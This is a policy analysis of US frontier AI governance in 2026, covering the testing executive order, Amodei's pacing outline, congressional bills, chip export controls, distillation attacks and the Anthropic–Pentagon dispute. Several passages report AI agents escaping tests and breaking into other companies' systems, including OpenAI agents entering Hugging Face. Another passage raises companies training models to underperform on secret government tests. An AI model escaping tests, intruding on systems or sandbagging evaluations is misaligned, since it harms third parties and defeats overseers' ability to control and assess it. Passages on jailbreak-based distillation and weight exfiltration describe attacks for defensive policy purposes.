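Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House abruptly cancelled the ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a blog post, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had intervened, warning the president that voluntary review could become something more fixed. Politico published a leaked draft the next day.

Lawyers and lobbyists have given different impressions of how much changed before June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text "nearly identical" to the draft that Politico published. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes it as friendlier to industry than earlier leaked drafts had suggested. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two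 notable changes. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. These accounts are compatible, because changing 90 days to 30 barely alters the text but removes two-thirds of the government's maximum testing time.

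BGR does not list the clause on licensing among the changes, so the draft that Sacks opposed probably already had it. If so, Sacks was worried that a voluntary scheme would come to work like a licence whatever the text said. Ropes & Gray similarly warned in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that companies feel they have to meet. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Sacks's prediction has therefore held up fairly well, although people who want binding rules would draw the opposite lesson, that Congress should write the licence into law.

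### What the order leaves out

The threshold measures only cyber capability. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if that model could guide a novice through making a pathogen or tended to evade its developer's control. General-purpose models often improve at many things together, so a model that is dangerous in biology may well pass the cyber threshold too, but the benchmark would still test only its hacking. Testing under NSM-25 had also covered those other dangers, so the order is narrower than the policy it followed.

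Amodei made this criticism within days of the signing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

Participation is also optional. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The largest American companies have reasons to cooperate, since many sell to the government. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has less reason to cooperate, and nobody can recall such a model once people have copies.

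The order does not clearly cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers use new models for their own coding and experiments before customers get them. The order sets the access period by counting back from a planned release, so the period has no start date if the company plans no release. A company may ask for a designation while a model is under development, but it does not have to. This gap matters because a model can do harm even when no customer is using it, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test.

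The order gives the government no power to stop a release, as critics say, but the government has stopped one anyway. The Congressional Research Service reported in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and treats this as a separate approach from the order. CNBC's sources said that the White House was also dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. One argument for a statute is therefore that it could limit the government, because officials who use informal pressure do not have to publish their criteria or give reasons.

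### The employees' letter and Amodei's outline

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The government could grant that request without putting any company under a legal duty, so the letter offers only limited support for binding rules. But it shows that many people building these systems want someone to be able to slow their development.

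In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) turned this argument into an outline for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

Under the outline, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators. These are independent inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, who would check that the company's safety practices work as described. The government could block a release, a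 training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through "a well-defined administrative process". These provisions would fill all four gaps in the order.

The most novel provision would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models. The company would have to keep using older models for that research, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. The outline does not call for a general pause, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

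Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports most of this but considers it far too weak. Using its model, the group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on itself would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

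If the estimates are roughly right, the waiting period would not slow the technology down much. It may be more useful for inspection, since evaluators would have two or three months with a model before the company could use it to build something more capable. That benefit depends on evaluators knowing what to look for. Lifland accepts that, given the state of the science, decisions to block a model will involve contested judgments, but still prefers that the government make them because companies would otherwise be judging their own products.

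### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills on July 23. The original FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

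Stronger proposals followed the summer's security incidents. On November 19, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the resulting SAFE AI Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

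The table shows the position in early December 2026. A dash marks a subject on which published accounts report nothing.

| Bill | Sponsors and status | Main duties | Government power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D); discussion draft | Transparency, assessments, security testing | – | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
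| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D); introduced | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size | – | Sets uniform national standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R); introduced | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Checks by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
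| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R); discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; federal safety standards; liability for harm to third parties | Yes, including emergency orders | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D); introduced | Checks by independent organisations; approval before release | Yes, through licensing | Leaves stronger laws in place |

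The bills differ in whom they cover. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, described the July FRONTIER Act as focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Officials can check a company's size easily, but a small company can build a dangerous model, perhaps by adapting someone else's. A capability threshold like the one in Executive Order 14409 would cover that company, though only after someone had tested its model.

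The bills also differ in who would check the models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave the checks to independent organisations. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress needs to require independent monitors at every company. A voluntary scheme may miss the companies that most need monitoring, because it covers only those that volunteer.

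Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with AI that builds better AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into them. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act goes further than Amodei's waiting period, which would delay the use of a new model but not cap its abilities.

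The bill's main weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not have to follow them until December 2028. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the secretary could halt a model before the government had set the safety standards for judging it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons and a quick court review for any emergency order.

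None of these bills is likely to become law before the new Congress meets on January 3, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Any bill will still have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber and therefore needs Republican votes, and only one of the three strongest bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor.

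### Whether federal law should override the states

Much of the bargaining in Congress concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Opponents worry that Congress will cancel the states' protections and put little in their place.

The Trump administration has consistently favoured preemption. In December 2025 Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary, describes that proposal as overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The July FRONTIER Act offered more in exchange for preemption by adding new federal duties to uniform standards.

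The newest bills would no longer preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Amodei also opposes broad preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

California lawmakers opened their new session with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The Great American AI Act could override some of those rules if Congress adopted its current draft.

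Leaving preemption out would protect such rules but might lose votes. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Narrower preemption would be easier to justify on security grounds. States generally cannot run tests that depend on classified information, so Congress could reasonably make those a federal task. That reasoning does not support overriding state incident-reporting rules or liability law, because neither requires classified information.

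### What opponents fear

The administration's general position, which Trump stated in the order's opening section, is that it will not "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Mandatory reviews take time, which could leave hospitals and other defenders exposed for longer, just as slow purchasing leaves agencies exposed. If American companies have to wait for reviews and Chinese companies do not, the Chinese companies also gain that time.

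Binding rules differ in how much they slow developers. The government can test a model while the company is still preparing its release, so a 30-day review need not cause any delay. A ban on using a new model for research would slow its developer more, because it takes effect when the model would be most useful to them. Lifland roughly estimates the delay at two months, which would be serious if the American lead over China were only a few months. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China, mainly controls on chips.

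Legislation can also be slower than cooperation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that administration officials and company leaders agreed on December 3 to set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines are much sooner than the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, though a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

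Sacks has a different objection to Amodei's plan. Axios reported in December that he called it "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. The advantage usually comes from the cost of complying. If every developer had to pay $10 million for an audit, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a new competitor might never start. Anthropic has also already adopted some of Amodei's proposals, so a law that imposed them on everyone would cost its rivals more.

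The charge deserves to be taken seriously, but parts of the plan don't fit it well. A company trying to protect itself would normally want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both. The waiting period would restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Congress can also exempt small developers, as the July FRONTIER Act partly does by scaling its duties to a developer's size.

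The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a better example of what Sacks describes. It finds that a proposal from OpenAI specifies preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A law that followed the proposal's sequence could remove state rules before anything replaced them.

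Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, which is too sweeping if it refers to regulation in general. Newsweek quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as writing that governments will need to define the safe frontier for AI development in law in 2027.

The current voluntary system is open to the same charge of capture. The agencies finalised the framework for early access in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not released it, and Conner found it still unreleased in mid-October. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups told Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage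 smaller and open-source developers. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. The choice of trusted partners adds to the problem, since a bank with early access to the best model has an advantage over a bank without it.

Secrecy also makes the standards hard to contest. Ropes & Gray explains that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the NSA's threshold, and that outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they usually can with federal standards. Foreign developers may not want to give their models to an American spy agency. The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because a company could train its model to do badly on them and attackers could learn which flaws the government is looking for. It has much less reason to hide the procedure, and the coalition asked mainly for the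 framework's standards, structure and operating details.

A binding law could make this worse. A company that thinks a secret designation is mistaken can now refuse to take part, at least formally. Under a licensing law, it could not sell the model without approval, so it would need a way to challenge the decision. Congress could require the regulator to publish its procedures and give the company its reasons, and could let a judge examine the classified test results in private. The order provides none of these protections and, like NSPM-11, disclaims any enforceable rights.

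## The case for putting protection from adversaries first

The bills on frontier models would all place duties on American developers. Another group in Washington thinks the main danger comes from abroad, above all from China obtaining American models or the chips to build its own. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of a hawkish think tank, organised the *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which calls America's lead in AI "real but fragile". FDD Action (2026) warned in its June statement on the letter that China is closing the gap through smuggling, remote use of cloud computers, distillation attacks and its own chip production.

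The strongest version of this view is that rules on American users and developers are misdirected because they bind only people within reach of American law. If Congress required every developer to train its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, a Chinese intelligence agency with a stolen copy of a model could still retrain it to help.

People can worry about China without opposing domestic rules. Senator Warren supports all three chip bills now before Congress and has attacked the voluntary review of models as too weak. Protecting models from theft also requires action by the American developers who hold them, so a serious security policy may mean new rules for those developers.

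### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in files. Anyone who copies the files has the whole model. They can train away its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. A thief could hack the developer's network, recruit an employee or break into a data centre where the model runs.

Developers can defend themselves by limiting access to the weights, encrypting the files, vetting staff and watching what leaves the network. The files are also large, which makes them slow to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An intruder who could send out 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to copy it. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from those machines at one megabit a second, the same theft would take about three months, leaving the developer much more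 time to notice it.

These precautions also slow the company's researchers, who need the weights for their work. The developer alone bears that delay, while much of the harm would fall on the country as a whole if China steals the model. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on security than the national interest requires.

### Distillation attacks and the April accusation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model at scale and without permission. For example, an attacker could have a model solve 100,000 programming problems and use the solutions to train a competing model. The attacker never gets the original model's weights, so the new model copies only some of its abilities.

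Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that on April 23, 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of doing this on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) says his memo described proxy accounts that hid who was asking and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

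The most specific public evidence came from the companies. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed attacks in February. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* adds that Anthropic blamed the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, while OpenAI accused DeepSeek.

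All three companies compete with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific, and three rivals probably did not all make up the problem. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the accusation to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. That unease may explain Washington's interest, but it does not show that the fraudulent accounts were harmless or did not exist.

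The figures also do not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Asia Times reports that Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the memo also warns that distillation lets attackers strip out security protocols. A partial copy could therefore still be dangerous.

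These attacks are hard to stop because the answers that make a model useful to customers are also good training data. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer could reach that number too, so a limit on each account would not catch the attackers. A company has to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that fit together into one large set. It can also verify customers' identities and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, though both make the product less convenient for honest users. Attackers blocked by one company can move to another, so companies benefit from sharing what they find.

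The April memo promised such information sharing but imposed no sanctions. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. As of December 9, there was no report that Congress had passed it. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) also recommends that the government address the link between distillation and access to chips. This is sensible because an attacker who has collected millions of answers still needs chips to train a model on them.

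### The AI Security Center's partnerships

NSPM-11 responds to both theft and distillation mainly through cooperation with companies. The partnerships the White House ordered by October 3 are open to "willing" companies and run through the NSA's AI Security Center. Congress had already provided for the center in the fiscal 2025 NDAA, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

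Under the partnerships, agencies and companies may share intelligence on threats and run joint exercises in which testers attack a company's AI. Agencies may also help vet staff, protect data centres and carry out security research that companies cannot do alone.

Some of this help is available only from the government. The NSA might know that a group of servers belongs to a Chinese intelligence unit, and a company with that information could search its records for connections from those servers. A company also cannot check job applicants against classified files.

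As of December 9, there was no public report that the center had formed any of these partnerships. They may exist but be unreported, because neither side would want to reveal how it protects a model.

The more serious objection is that NSPM-11 orders "baseline AI security practices" for the national security enterprise but sets no security standard for the companies. A developer that declines to join the partnerships and protects its model weights poorly breaks no rule in the memorandum. In the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen counts the partnerships among the government's incentives for AI companies. Like government contracts, they have little influence on a company that does not want the government's business.

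Uneven security is a particular problem because a thief needs only one good model. If five companies have models of similar ability and four guard them well, the thief can go to the fifth. A minimum standard for every frontier developer would address this much better than excellent partnerships with most of them. The standard would also be a binding rule on American developers, and people who hold the strongest version of the protection-first view consider such rules a distraction.

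### How China gets American chips

Chips are easier to control than models because nobody can copy them over the internet. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, and an American company, Nvidia, designs many of the best ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may export to China.

US policy in late 2026 allows some chip sales to China. The government considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wants to ban sales of the most advanced chips and describes the ban as writing President Trump's existing restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

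The US government approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China, according to records that a House committee released in November, which are covered in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

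The total counts chips approved for China, not chips that arrived there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences. The approvals are therefore better evidence of the administration's policy than of China's computing power.

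Smugglers avoid the licences through a buyer in a third country, who orders servers for a local data centre and ships them on. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, took part in such a scheme. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also restricted seven Asian firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

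A Chinese developer can also rent American chips in a data centre outside China and train the same model there. A rule about shipping chips to China does not cover this, because no chip enters the country.

### What the fiscal 2027 NDAA does on chips

The House text of the NDAA released on December 8 includes three chip bills, which deal with sales, smuggling and manufacturing equipment.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers sales, would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Faisal reports that Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

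The version of the bill introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), classifies chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000. The bill set its upper threshold between the two, at 21,000. It also went further than the ban described in December, because it would have cancelled existing licences and blocked new ones until the administration gave Congress an AI strategy.

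The 30-day review may give Congress little power to block chip exports. FDD Action wants Congress to treat them like foreign arms sales, which Congress can normally block only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. If the chip review works the same way, lawmakers will get a warning and a chance to object, but the president will usually be able to overrule them.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. One possible method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can confirm that a chip is near Singapore and not Beijing, but if a smuggler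 unplugged the chip, officials would know only that it had stopped responding.

The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, which are made mainly by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened the Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing them. McGuire said the Act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy.

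On December 9, The Business Times expected Congress to approve the controls within days. The bills had broad support well before then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. But Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills. Nvidia and the White House had gotten the GAIN AI Act removed from the previous year's NDAA. According to Lawfare, that act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

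The politics changed partly because Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang denied sharing sensitive information. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), thinks Trump would have to sign an NDAA that contained the bills because of the military money in it.

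### What a lead of a few months is worth

The case for secrecy depends partly on how far ahead American models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

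Both figures leave out the stronger models that American developers have not released, so the American lead over China at the frontier is probably longer than they suggest. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a model trained on another model's answers. But a Chinese developer could have a closed model better than anything it publishes.

If a Chinese developer can match a public American model in three months on its own, stealing that model's weights on the day of release saves it about three months, and stealing them before release saves more. American developers have to protect each new model because old secrets soon lose most of their value.

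A few months can matter in cybersecurity. Suppose a closed model gains a new ability to find software flaws in April. By Epoch AI's estimate, anyone could download a model with a similar ability by October or November. Hospitals and power companies would have until then to use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Executive Order 14409's early access for trusted partners is meant for this kind of work. Protecting the weights only delays attacks if nobody fixes the flaws in that time.

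The short lead also supports the objection that American developers would lose too much of it during Amodei's proposed waiting period. But the same figures show the limits of keeping models from China. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, criminals everywhere can use it, so American agencies need defences whether or not theft was involved.

Chips keep their value longer than secrets do. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run about ten times as many copies to search for software flaws or do research. A narrow gap between models therefore weakens the case for relying on secrecy but strengthens the case for chip controls.

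### Whether controls help China's chip industry

Opponents of strict controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chips sooner. This is plausible, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a guaranteed customer for a Chinese chipmaker. The applications to send China 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese chips do not yet meet demand, and also show how large a market a ban would leave to Chinese suppliers.

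The MATCH Act is the best answer to this objection, since guaranteed customers are much less useful to a chipmaker that cannot buy the machines to make advanced chips. But it needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. The softer rule on servicing also matters because these machines need regular maintenance. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing has attacked the package as a threat to global supply chains.

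Together, controls on chips and equipment probably delay China more than they help it over the next few years. Over ten or fifteen years, the effect could reverse if China builds an industry that no longer needs American suppliers. That risk is easier to accept for people who expect AI to decide the balance of power soon than for those who expect a long competition.

### Selling chips while guarding models

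The administration's trade policy conflicts with its security aims. In April the administration accused China of copying American models, in the middle of a six-month period when it approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were approved buyers, and all four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some buyers were added to the list only after officials approved their licences, so officials did not always have that warning when they made the decision.

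The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The sources are anonymous, but the approvals themselves are documented.

Selling older chips to China earns money for American companies and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But this case for selling is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese access to American AI is the main danger to the United States. A law that fixes which chips are off limits would settle part of the conflict between these positions, because officials could not trade those chips for other concessions while the ban lasted.

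### Dangers that both countries share

Export controls do little about accidents. During the summer, American AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the United States government. Keeping its models secret would not have made either country safer, and both would need a quick way to explain what had happened.

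The two governments have taken a first step. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after that month's summit. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November and reportedly agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

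Talks with China and export controls can interfere with each other. Axios noted in April that the distillation accusation could complicate Trump's visit to Beijing. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the opposite worry, that talks could weaken controls. Senate Democrats pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi. The 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would make it harder for Trump to trade them away, but would also leave American negotiators with less to offer. An incident channel should be easier to protect from this bargaining than a broad agreement on AI, because each side benefits from a warning even when it otherwise distrusts the other.

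## Who decides what the government may do with a company's model

People who want agencies to adopt AI quickly and people who want firm limits on its use disagree about whether a company that sells a model to the government may restrict what the government does with it. The main test so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began over two bans in Anthropic's usage policy and has led to two conflicting federal court rulings.

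### Two limits and a demand

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the facts, few of which the two sides dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of the model for national security customers, mostly through other contractors' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked the model to do nor stop it by technical means.

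The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a danger. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that the law lagged behind AI and feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

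The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its best evidence is a court declaration by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Amodei. Michael stated that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. If so, the objection is serious, because a commander may not have time to wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

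Michael also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeals ruling, cites media reports identifying the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

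### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods that national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to national defence.

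Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

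Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to his decision under section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010. The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave it sole power to review decisions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

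| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| First ruling | March 26: court blocked the designation | April 8: court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
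| Free speech | Government retaliated unlawfully | Government did not retaliate |
| Notice to the company | Government had to give it beforehand | Government could give it afterwards |

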